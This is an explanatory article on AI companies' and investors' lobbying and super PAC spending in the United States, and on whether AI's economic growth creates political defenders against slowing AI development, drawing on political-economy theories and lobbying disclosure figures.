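# AI industry political spending and lobbying against limits on AI development

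## What is the claim that AI's growth creates its own political defenders?

AI companies, their executives and their investors have become large political spenders in the United States since 2023. They hire lobbyists, campaign against state bills, press Congress to override state AI laws, and fund committees that spend money on elections. During the same period, researchers, campaigners and some politicians have argued that governments should slow AI down. In this debate, a slowdown is any measure that would delay the training or release of more capable AI models, from a hold on a single release to a full pause. It would most restrict frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose models.

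People who favour a slowdown often warn that it will get harder to achieve the longer it is delayed, because more people will have the means and the motive to prevent it as AI spreads through the economy. Entrenchment is the process by which a technology becomes hard to restrict because revenue, jobs, investments and routines depend on it. A self-protecting constituency is a group that gains from a technology and uses part of the gain to defend it politically. The claim is that entrenchment creates self-protecting constituencies, which get stronger as the technology spreads.

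If the claim is right, gradual progress in AI is less reassuring than many people think. They expect it to be safer than a sudden jump because things would go wrong while the systems are still fairly weak, giving legislators time to learn and voters time to make up their minds. But during those years companies would also be selling products, hiring staff, building data centres and issuing shares, all of which create people who would lose from a slowdown. This would make the extra time less useful, and the case for acting early stronger, than if the claim were wrong.

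### Who has argued it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest academic version of the claim, although lobbying is only one part of its much larger argument. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human labour and thought. AI that replaces the labour removes the second reason and weakens the first. According to the paper, people would "not necessarily" notice and coordinate to stop this, because firms that profit from replacing workers with AI will use their growing economic power to shape policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy will let them accumulate more economic power.

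The paper lists familiar means of influence: lobbying, campaign donations and the purchase of media outlets. Even without being asked for favours, politicians tend to look after whoever keeps their constituents prosperous. AI also becomes entrenched because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get round it. As evidence, the paper cites the tobacco industry's decades of influence over policy and culture, along with present incentives. This shows how such a loop could run, but not how fast it is running or whether AI money has yet changed a law.

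The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, endorses the argument and makes it more urgent. He says that "gradual" may mean a handful of years, and that stopping the deployment of AI would be much harder than stopping its development, because firms, individuals and nations would all be competing to use it. He also answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who he says assumed that humans would own, and so control, every AI system. The claim about lobbying holds whichever of them is right, because it requires only human owners who want to keep their profits.

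Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the most direct statement of the political claim. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI should they ever want to. He separates two causes that looser versions of the claim conflate. First, AI companies will probably grow in economic and political power, and he expects them to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. Second, the rest of society becomes more dependent on AI as it enters the economy, the military and daily life, which makes restraint more visibly disruptive. He rates company influence as reversible and societal dependence as difficult to reverse, and thinks each makes the other worse. These ratings are his judgement rather than findings from data, but if they are roughly correct, the industry's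 political spending is easier to address than society's dependence on AI.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, applies the same reasoning to a dispute among people who all want a pause. Some would wait until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled humans, arguing that it would not be catastrophically dangerous before then and could help with safety research. Dickens replies that industry lobbyists would fight a pause harder at that point because AI would be so valuable. The main objection he gives to his own view is that the public already dislikes AI, and job losses might create enough political will to outweigh the industry's money.

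Some of those who stand to gain make similar claims. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) singled this out as the essay's bleakest passage. Fortune (2026) reports that he also warns of personal fortunes in the trillions and the outsize political influence they would bring. Amodei runs Anthropic, a frontier developer that does its own lobbying, so his warning covers his own company. It is good evidence that people inside the industry feel the incentive, but it does little to show that the incentive is strong enough to prevent restraint. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Carvalho explicitly treats as a tail risk a related outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic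 institutions.

### The opposite prediction

The policy writer Anton Leicht reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*. He thinks AI's political support is fragile and compares it to support for nuclear power, which looked like an obvious winner in the mid-1950s, with superpower governments behind it. Nuclear power's growth in the United States stalled after the Three Mile Island accident. He argues that an AI disaster could stall AI's growth too, as could a change of party in Washington, now that prominent technology figures have allied themselves with the Republicans.

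Leicht also argues that the people a technology displaces have entrenched positions of their own. American dockworkers recently blocked port automation, even though rival countries had already automated their ports and the gains were clear. Leicht expects "quite a lot of powerful AI longshoremen", because AI threatens a good deal of white-collar work and white-collar workers are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers.

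I think the nuclear comparison can also support the entrenchment claim, because nuclear power met political limits while it supplied a modest share of electricity and other fuels could fill the gap. Fossil fuels, which the whole economy uses, have been far harder to restrict. A defender of the claim could accept everything Leicht writes about reactors and conclude that the time to restrict a technology is early. The dockworkers are harder for that defender to explain, since the organised interest in that case favoured delay and won.

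### How money reaches American politics

Lobbying is paid contact with legislators or officials to influence policy. Federal law requires lobbyists and the organisations that employ them to report it each quarter, and states keep their own registers. Companies also pay dues to trade associations, which lobby in their own name. A record of who opposed a bill may therefore list an association but none of its member companies.

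A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Its spending on advertisements for or against a candidate is called an independent expenditure. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but many nonprofits don't have to. Political spending by those nonprofits is called dark money.

One network can use several of these instruments at once. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and others. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* describes it as a set of super PACs and nonprofits whose declared purpose is to elect "pro-innovation candidates", but the publication, which is hostile to the network, interprets the money as a way to discourage AI regulation. A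 linked nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In early 2026, the main super PAC sent funds to American Mission PAC, Think Big PAC and a state-level committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A viewer who sees one of those names in an advertisement has to trace the filings back to find an AI investor. Groups that want stricter AI rules can use the same instruments, under the same disclosure rules.

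### A moratorium on state laws is not a pause

Much of this money has gone into a fight over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can bar states from regulating a matter at all, or it can choose floor preemption, which displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. A state-law moratorium is a federal ban, for a fixed period, on states making or enforcing AI laws. Build American AI's organisers want AI regulated at the federal level. According to Axios, the industry wants this because it dislikes differing state policies and fears that some states will overregulate.

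The word "moratorium" can be confusing because it can mean a ban on state AI laws, which restricts legislatures, but campaigners also use it for a pause in AI development, which restricts laboratories. Under the pause that Barnett describes, governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories make them, and restrict research that would make the limit ineffective. Other countries would verify these measures. People could keep using existing AI systems.

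So spending on preemption is not, on its face, spending against a pause. The two overlap when a state law would itself hold back a model, for instance by forbidding its release until the developer meets a safety condition. Preempting that law would remove a slowdown in the broad sense, though one far weaker than the regime Barnett has in mind.

### Five steps and their tests

Put as a chain, the claim has five links, and somebody who doubts it can break it at any of them.

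| Step | What one would see if it is true | What one would see if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deployment yields revenue and equity | Sales and company valuations rise as use spreads, and the gains go to people who would lose from a slowdown | Competition passes most of the gain to customers, or the money in politics comes from fortunes older than the AI boom |
| 2. The holders turn some of it into political spending | Spending rises with revenue or valuation, and companies start to spend as they grow | Spending jumps when a bill threatens and drops when the bill dies, whatever revenue does |
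| 3. The spending is aimed at limits on development | Companies and their groups oppose measures that would delay training or release | The money goes to power supply, copyright or government contracts, or companies back some delays |
| 4. It grows faster than the opposition | The industry's lead widens in money, organisation and votes | Displaced workers, threatened professions and worried voters organise as fast or faster |
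| 5. It makes a slowdown less likely | Limits fail or shrink where the industry spends, and survive in similar places where it does not | Limits do equally well with and without the spending |

Equity matters in the first step because its ownership can spread. A reader of Dickens's post asked how stock-market listings would affect the difficulty of a pause. One plausible answer is that pension and index funds would buy the listed shares, giving their savers a small stake in continued growth that they didn't choose.

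The aim of the spending is harder to determine than its size. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future would also help counter the case for regulation made by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two Turing Award winners who warn about more powerful AI. That suggests the group is concerned with AI development rather than, say, tax treatment. But a group could dispute the two scientists' case without opposing a particular delay, and only its positions on actual bills can establish whether it does.

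Comparing the industry's political power with its opponents' is difficult because companies have money, while their opponents may mostly have votes. Counting only dollars would nearly always favour the claim, but it would be misleading. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that frontier developers could wield great political influence, but it also lists established groups whose interests AI threatens, including lawyers, the healthcare industry, educators, financial services and the media. Several of these groups have long experience of getting their way with legislators.

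The hardest link to test is whether the spending changes anything, since nobody can observe the same legislature without the money. Elections offer only a partial check. In July 2026, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not definitively winning or losing on AI alone. That is some evidence against the idea that AI money decides races, but a legislator might still drop a bill for fear of becoming the next target.

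### Other explanations for the same events

If the industry spends heavily on politics and no slowdown follows, AI's growth is not necessarily the reason, because four rival explanations fit much of the same evidence.

The simplest alternative explanation is ordinary corporate lobbying. Industries have long fought costly rules, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" modeled on the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. On this view, the threat of regulation drives the spending, and growth only provides the money. The timing of the spending can help distinguish the two explanations. A defensive industry should spend most when bills that threaten it are pending, while a self-protecting constituency should keep building its political strength even in years without such bills.

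Founders' ideology is another possible explanation for the spending. Barnett observes that running an AI company attracts people who already believe in the upside of advanced AI. Such people might spend on politics even at a loss. Axios reported that all the money Leading the Future's main super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two co-founders. Both co-founders were rich long before the AI boom, so ideology would explain these donations about as well as AI profits do.

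If party alignment explains the spending, AI policy is a side effect of a wider alliance between technology figures and Republicans, which worries Leicht. Spending should then follow the party's fortunes and largely ignore candidates' records on AI. Leading the Future's choice of leaders fits this explanation badly, because one had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and the other for the Republican Mitt Romney, according to Fortune.

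The effect of rivalry with China is the hardest to separate from lobbying, because the rivalry is both a possible cause of governments' refusal to slow AI development and an argument lobbyists use. Governments may refuse because they fear falling behind, regardless of donations, and Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states separately from companies' interest in future profits. Yet *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies increasingly presenting themselves as essential to national security, which suggests that some of the fear reaches officials through the industry. If officials who take no AI money and distrust the companies reject a slowdown on the same grounds as everyone else, the rivalry has an effect independent of lobbying.

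## Why would a growing industry be expected to resist limits on itself?

The claim that AI creates its own political defenders draws on the work of political scientists and economists who studied oil refiners, railways, pensioners and company managers before the AI industry existed. They broadly agree that a firm has reason to fight a rule that would cost it money, but they disagree about how often it wins and whether it wins more often as its industry grows.

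### Small groups with large stakes

Explanations usually start with the economist Mancur Olson, who attacked the assumption that people who share an interest will act together to advance it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a lobbying campaign defeats a tax, everyone who would have paid the tax gains, including those who gave nothing to the campaign. Those who gave nothing are free riders, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines as people who receive a benefit without contributing to the cost of producing it.

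Suppose a campaign would bring a group a total gain V at a cost C, and one member would get a fraction F of the gain. That member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if F × V is greater than C. One of four equal firms gets a quarter of the gain and may well pass this test, but one of 100 million households never will. A small subgroup may also come out ahead by sharing the cost, even if nobody else pays. Large groups generally need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether each member contributes. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, also describes an "exploitation of the great by the small", in which the member with the most at stake pays and the smaller ones benefit without paying.

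The economist Vilfredo Pareto had made a similar point about tariffs. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the total to one man, he will work hard to get it passed, and the thousand will barely resist.

The mix of lobbies in Washington partly supports Olson's theory. According to the teaching chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, corporations and trade or professional associations made up about 52% of the organised interests in a 2006 directory, while public interest groups made up 4%. But the number of public interest groups had grown by 123% since 1981, twice the rate for corporations. People give money and time to causes that will never benefit them personally, and Olson's theory does not explain this well.

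### Rules that an industry wants

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Industries often prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. American oil refiners, for example, got import quotas, which by his figures cost consumers $5 billion or more a year.

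Stigler's best evidence comes from state limits on trucks, which by the early 1930s were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Every state limited their size and weight, and Stigler compared the limits across 48 states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the average rail haul was long (so trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and vets, gave much weaker results, as Stigler admitted.

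Stigler also comes close to the claim about growth. He thought that larger industries ask for more expensive favours and provoke more opposition, so legislation costs them more. But he expected this cost to grow more slowly than the industry, which would make political spending better value as an industry grows. He thought this was probable but didn't test it.

People now call this theory "regulatory capture", meaning that rules come to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. Some admirers think he overclaimed, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists this first among the article's five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a softer version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022),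 in which even rules that improve health or safety can favour large firms because small ones struggle with the fixed costs. His examples are the US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market.

This suggests that large AI developers might welcome some regulation. A $50 million testing requirement would be a nuisance to a frontier developer but would put a start-up out of business. Large developers are less likely to welcome a slowdown, because it falls mainly on the leading companies.

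### A slowdown in Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was much too simple, and he set out an alternative in a 1980 book. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the book, says that doubts about capture theory seem to have been a main reason for it. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The examples below come from the version of his table in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021).

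| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight and bargain (antitrust) | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody must rouse an unorganised public against an organised opponent (clean air) |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics: an organised group quietly collects (farm subsidies) | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much organisation (labour regulation) |

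An AI slowdown fits best under entrepreneurial politics. The frontier developers, their investors and their suppliers would bear heavy and obvious costs, while the benefit, a lower risk of disaster and more time to prepare, would go to everyone in small or uncertain amounts. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* observes that future victims of gun violence can't organise because they don't yet know who they are. The same is true of people who might be harmed by a future AI model.

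Wilson didn't think the organised side always won, which leaves some hope for a slowdown. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) quotes Wilson's example of the American car safety laws of the 1960s, which Congress passed over the objections of well-organised business groups. In this kind of politics, legislators gain from publicity and have little to lose. They present the issue as an evil, ideally one linked to a named company, and they resist compromise because moral appeal attracts support for the bill.

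Wilson also distinguished between adopting a new policy and amending an old one. A major new policy usually needs a change in public opinion, which may come from a dramatic event, unusual leadership, a new elite or ideas spreading through the media. Organised groups can seldom cause that change alone. Fights over amending a policy depend more on who gains and who loses. An AI company might therefore have little influence in the month after a disaster and much more two years later, when officials are revising the details and few voters are watching.

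The placement is open to dispute. DeLong passes on an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asks what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Arguments about advanced AI normally involve this uncertainty. If voters come to believe that a slowdown would deny them cheaper services or medical advances, or lose ground to China, they'll see the costs as widely spread, and the politics will become majoritarian.

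Gustavsson's own objection is that the classification depends on the starting point. There is no pause today, so starting one looks like a cost to a few companies. If one were already in force, ending it would look like a favour to those same companies, and different people would have to rouse the public.

As AI spreads, a slowdown can also move to a different cell of the table. More customers, workers and savers come to depend on AI, so more people would lose from restraint, although developers still have the largest individual stakes. If people in threatened professions come to see a slowdown as protection for their jobs, its benefits become concentrated too, and there are organised groups on both sides. Leicht's example of dockworkers who blocked automation at American ports belongs in that cell.

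### Where the interests come from

Wilson largely took people's interests as given. The political scientist Paul Pierson, in his 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause*, argued that past policies create many of those interests. A programme gives its beneficiaries money and a reason to organise. People also choose jobs, buy houses and plan their retirement on the assumption that the programme will last. In his work on Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, Pierson used this to explain why both, though determined opponents of the welfare state, cut it much less than they had hoped. Cuts hurt identifiable people, who notice, while the savings are spread thinly over everyone else.

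Pierson wrote about government programmes, so his argument doesn't necessarily apply to a technology. It applies most directly where government has supported AI through tax breaks for data centres, public contracts or a federal law that overrides state rules. The effect he described could also favour a slowdown, because a licensing system would employ inspectors, auditors and safety evaluators who would have reasons to defend the system.

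Colgan and colleagues come closest to the claim about AI because they begin with the value of people's assets, which include labour and natural resources as well as capital. They treat climate politics as a contest between people whose assets cause warming, such as oil fields, and people whose assets warming threatens, such as coastal property. Policy changes the value of both kinds of asset, and so changes their owners' power to influence later policy. In their theory, more valuable assets bring more power, partly through lobbying and partly because officials hesitate to damage an important industry even when nobody lobbies them. This is very nearly the entrenchment claim, but they assume it rather than establish it.

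A conflict is "existential", in the article's terms, when an owner could lose something of central importance altogether. According to the article, fossil fuel owners put little effort into fighting environmentalists from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, relying on their economic weight and casting doubt on climate science. They began to mobilise actively after the late 1990s, as demands for climate policy grew. The five largest private oil companies now spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying, according to the article. This timing suggests that threats prompt the spending, which is as consistent with ordinary defensive lobbying as with the theory of assets.

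Owners who can leave an industry without losing much money have less reason to fight limits on it. An investment fund can sell its oil shares, whereas Saudi Arabia could hardly leave the oil business without a huge loss. Some owners come to support limits, as carmakers did when they began to hope for profits from electric vehicles.

How hard an AI company fights should therefore depend on the type of slowdown and on what else the company owns. A three-month delay to one release is an ordinary business loss. Under Barnett's pause, which leaves existing systems in use, developers would keep some revenue and continue using their data centres, but they would lose the part of their valuation that depends on future models. Google could fall back on its advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have much less besides AI. Workers whose skills AI makes worthless also lose an asset, so under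 the theory they should resist that loss too, though with less money.

*Existential Politics*, a University of Toronto summary of a later book by Green, says that the owners of green assets are fewer and politically weaker than fossil fuel companies. AI differs because the owners of its new assets are already rich.

### What is one percentage point worth?

A simple calculation shows why spending on politics can look cheap to a large company. All the figures here are illustrative.

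Take a firm with a run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) of $60 billion. A proposed rule would cost it three months of revenue, or $15 billion. If lobbying makes the rule one percentage point less likely, the expected saving is

60 × 0.25 × 0.01 = $0.15 billion

or $150 million. If the run rate doubles, so does this figure.

But a firm that loses sales also avoids the cost of serving those customers, so it should count lost profit rather than lost sales. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar of lost sales, the rule would cost it $6 billion and the percentage point would be worth $60 million. At 20 cents, the point would be worth $30 million. A firm that loses money on every sale would save money during the three months. It might fight the rule anyway, because its investors are paying for profits they expect years from now. If the rule would take 1% off a valuation of $900 billion,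 shareholders would lose $9 billion, and a percentage point would be worth $90 million to them whatever the current margin.

Suppose the large firm has three rivals, each with a run rate of $20 billion, the same 40% margin and the same three-month loss. Cutting the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth $60 million to the large firm and $20 million to each rival, or $120 million in total. If a campaign that achieves this costs $50 million, the large firm will pay for it alone, and the rivals can benefit without paying. If the campaign costs $100 million, no firm will pay for it alone, but all four would gain by sharing the bill through a trade association or a joint super PAC.

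Rivals have a reason to lobby for a rule that binds only the largest firm. If they picked up half of that firm's lost sales, they would gain $3 billion in profit, so raising the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point would be worth $30 million to them.

Suppose the rule would be worth $100 to each of 100 million households. Preventing a one-percentage-point drop in its chance of passing would then be worth $100 million to them in total, which is more than the drop is worth to the largest firm. But each household's share is only a dollar, so hardly anyone will join a campaign over it.

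These sums are the most that a firm should be willing to pay for a percentage point. They don't show what one costs, or whether lobbying can buy one at all. Answering those questions requires studies of what political money achieves.

### What holds an industry back

The economist Gary Becker gave one reason why an organised group can't keep winning more. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), he modelled politics as a contest in which each group chooses how much to spend on pressure based on what the others spend. One group's gain is another's loss, and some value is lost altogether because people change their behaviour to avoid a tax or qualify for a subsidy. This loss, called the deadweight cost, rises as the tax or subsidy grows. In a hypothetical case, the first extra dollar for the winners might cost the losers $1.10, and a later one $2. As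 the deadweight cost rises, the losers have more reason to fight back and the winners have less to gain by pushing further.

If AI does other people more harm than it earns for its owners, Becker's model predicts growing resistance from those it harms. But if AI is as useful as the companies say, a slowdown would waste a great deal of value, and a proposal for one could fail without any unfair influence, so its defeat is weak evidence that the industry bought the result. The model's main weakness here is its assumption that groups know they are losing and can act, since people whom a future system might harm exert no pressure today.

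The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that public attention limits business influence. His *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examined corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got what they wanted while voters paid little attention. Politicians deferred to managers' expertise, and technical committees did much of the work on the rules. Business had less success on executive pay, which angered voters.

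By Culpepper's argument, even if polls show that most people distrust AI, politicians have little to fear until those people care enough to vote on it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* adds that politicians sometimes act earlier if they think an unorganised public is likely enough to become angry. Very visible political spending might help provoke that anger, so a company could lose influence by spending more.

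### What each theory predicts for AI

| Theory | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Olson | A few large companies and investors pay for most of the industry's campaigning, while smaller firms ride free. |
| Stigler | Large developers support rules that burden their rivals and oppose rules that stop their own growth. |
| Wilson | A slowdown becomes law only after a shock or with unusually able advocates, and the industry regains ground when legislators amend it. |
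| Pierson | Favourable treatment for AI gets harder to withdraw each year, and so would a slowdown once it had a staff and beneficiaries. |
| Colgan and colleagues | Opposition increases with the length of the delay, and companies that own little besides AI fight hardest. |
| Becker | Opponents spend more as AI costs them more, so the industry's advantage stops growing at some point. |
| Culpepper | Companies do well on technical definitions and enforcement, and badly once AI decides votes. |

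Several of these explanations can be true together. A company might support testing rules, as Stigler would expect, and also fight hard against a pause, as Colgan and colleagues would expect. But Olson and Culpepper would disagree about a bill that the whole industry opposes and voters have begun to care about. On Olson's reasoning, the companies should still win because of their money and organisation, while Culpepper would expect legislators to start listening to the voters.

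## How much do AI companies spend on lobbying, and does it follow their revenue?

Lobbying is the easiest kind of political spending to check, because companies must report it to Congress every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Nvidia reported spending about $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each company (Infobae, 2026). Four years earlier, none of the three had a federal lobbyist, according to the reform group Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

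The table gives federal lobbying in millions of dollars. "About" marks a figure calculated from another total or from a percentage change.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 3.75 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 5.64 |
| Nvidia | about 0.6 | 0.64 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 5.1 (third quarter only) | about 24.3 | 26.29 | 19.0 |
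| Alphabet (Google) | 3.0 (third quarter, Google only) | about 14.9 | 16.62 | 9.4 (to June) |
| Microsoft | 2.3 (third quarter only) | about 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.6 (to June) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 0.12 (third quarter only) | about 0.3 (outside firms only) | 1.3 (third quarter only) | – |

Most of the 2024 and 2025 totals come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and the figures for single quarters of 2023 come from Axios (2023). Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Tech Oversight's *653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026) lists Issue One's early 2026 count by company.

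The older companies still spend far more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm. But Meta had already spent $5.1 million in the same quarter of 2023, when Anthropic spent at least $50,000. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which had little or no presence in Washington before the AI boom, raised their combined annual lobbying spending by about $7.9 million. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft raised theirs by about $3.5 million, so the first three accounted for roughly two thirds of the six companies' increase.

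### Why published totals disagree

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the three figures above add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two used the lobbying law's definition. The tax-code definition includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public, so Nvidia's figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, but this can't explain why the same three figures would add up to two different totals.

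Double counting is a more likely cause. A company with its own lobbyists reports everything it spends on lobbying, including fees to outside firms. Those firms report the same fees as income, so adding the two sets of filings counts the fees twice. The watchdog's total since the start of 2024 is about $37 million, while the table's is roughly $28 million. If double counting explains the gap, both of the watchdog's totals are about 30% too high, which fits with the three companies spending a fairly steady share of their budgets on outside firms.

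The same mistake would explain two inflated figures for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times count of $380,000 for 2023 and $1.8 million for the first half of 2025. The Brennan Center gives more than $1.7 million for the same half-year. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025, so it would have had to spend $1.24 million in the second to reach $1.8 million. But UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI first spent more than $1 million in a quarter in 2026. For 2023, the lower figure of $260,000 fits better with the Revolving Door Project's total of $5.01 million for 2023 to 2025, since OpenAI spent $4.75 million in 2024 and 2025 combined.

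The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2023 spending at $210,000, while PowerMap (2026) puts it at $280,000, and the other totals don't show which is right. Issue One's analysis puts Nvidia's 2025 total at $4.95 million, while Infobae puts it at $6 million. Alphabet's total depends on which companies one includes. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One counts $5.3 million for Alphabet, while Axios gives $3.57 million for Google, probably because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries.

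These disagreements don't change the direction of the trend. They matter more when comparing two periods, since a reporter who takes one year's figure from a direct count and the next year's from a double count will find growth that didn't happen.

### Lobbying per dollar of revenue

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said the company's revenue run rate was $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Amodei has said Anthropic's grew from about $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion a year later and around $9 billion at the end of 2025. The 2026 figures are less certain. Reuters reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Press reports put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion in August and near $70 billion in late September.

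The 2026 rows below scale nine months of lobbying up to a full year.

| | Lobbying ($ million) | Run rate ($ billion) | Lobbying per $1 million of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023 | 0.26 | 2 | $130 |
| OpenAI 2024 | 1.76 | 6 | $293 |
| OpenAI 2025 | 2.99 | 20 | $150 |
| OpenAI 2026 | 5.0 | 40 to 70 | $71 to $125 |
| Anthropic 2023 | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.1 | $2,100 to $2,800 |
| Anthropic 2024 | 0.72 | 1 | $720 |
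| Anthropic 2025 | 3.1 | 9 | $344 |
| Anthropic 2026 | 7.5 | 65 | $116 |

OpenAI's spending on lobbying grew about 19-fold in three years and Anthropic's grew at least 27-fold, but neither company now spends a larger share of its revenue on lobbying than it did in 2023. Anthropic's share has fallen every year. OpenAI's share more than doubled in 2024, its first full year with federal lobbyists, and has fallen since.

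The calculation uses year-end run rates, which overstate what a fast-growing company earned during the year. Averaging the run rates from the start and end of the year gives a fairer denominator. Both companies' ratios are then higher but still decline, OpenAI's from $440 in 2024 to $230 in 2025 and Anthropic's from about $1,300 to $620.

A more serious limit is that lobbying is only one kind of political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterms, many times what OpenAI and Anthropic have ever spent on federal lobbying. Much of that came from individuals, so it shouldn't be included in a company's ratio of spending to revenue, but the industry's total political spending may well have grown faster than its revenue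 in 2026.

The falling share of revenue spent on lobbying counts against a simple version of the claim that AI's growth creates its defenders, in which each new dollar of revenue brings a fixed amount of lobbying. But a company with ten times as many customers doesn't need ten times as many lobbyists, and legislators are meeting a growing number of lobbyists even as the share falls. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that OpenAI had three outside lobbyists in 2023 and 15 by the middle of 2024. It also describes a global affairs department of 35 people, which OpenAI expected to expand to 50 by the end of that year.

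The low share of revenue spent on lobbying also means that the companies could spend much more. If Anthropic spent the same share as in 2024, it would now be spending about $47 million a year, well above Meta's record. OpenAI's share in 2025 was already close to Meta's, which was around $130 per million dollars of revenue, on revenue of about $200 billion. If a rule would take 1% off a $900 billion valuation, making that rule about 0.08 percentage points less likely would be worth as much as Anthropic's whole lobbying budget for 2026.

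### Growth or threats?

Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying in 2024, hardly more than the year before, even though its sales and share price soared. In 2025 its annual total rose nearly eightfold, and most of the increase came suddenly. Its spending went from $620,000 in the second quarter to $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), while officials were debating which chips it could sell abroad. Nvidia had grown enough to afford this years earlier, but it seems to have waited until Washington's decisions affected its sales.

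Meta and Microsoft don't fit the revenue explanation well either. Microsoft's lobbying spending fell 2% in 2025. Meta spent about $900,000 less on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*). Both companies were investing heavily in AI at the time. A company with a large Washington office can apparently have its existing lobbyists cover AI without spending more. Some of the steep growth in lobbying spending at OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be the one-off cost of setting up such an office, in which case the growth should slow.

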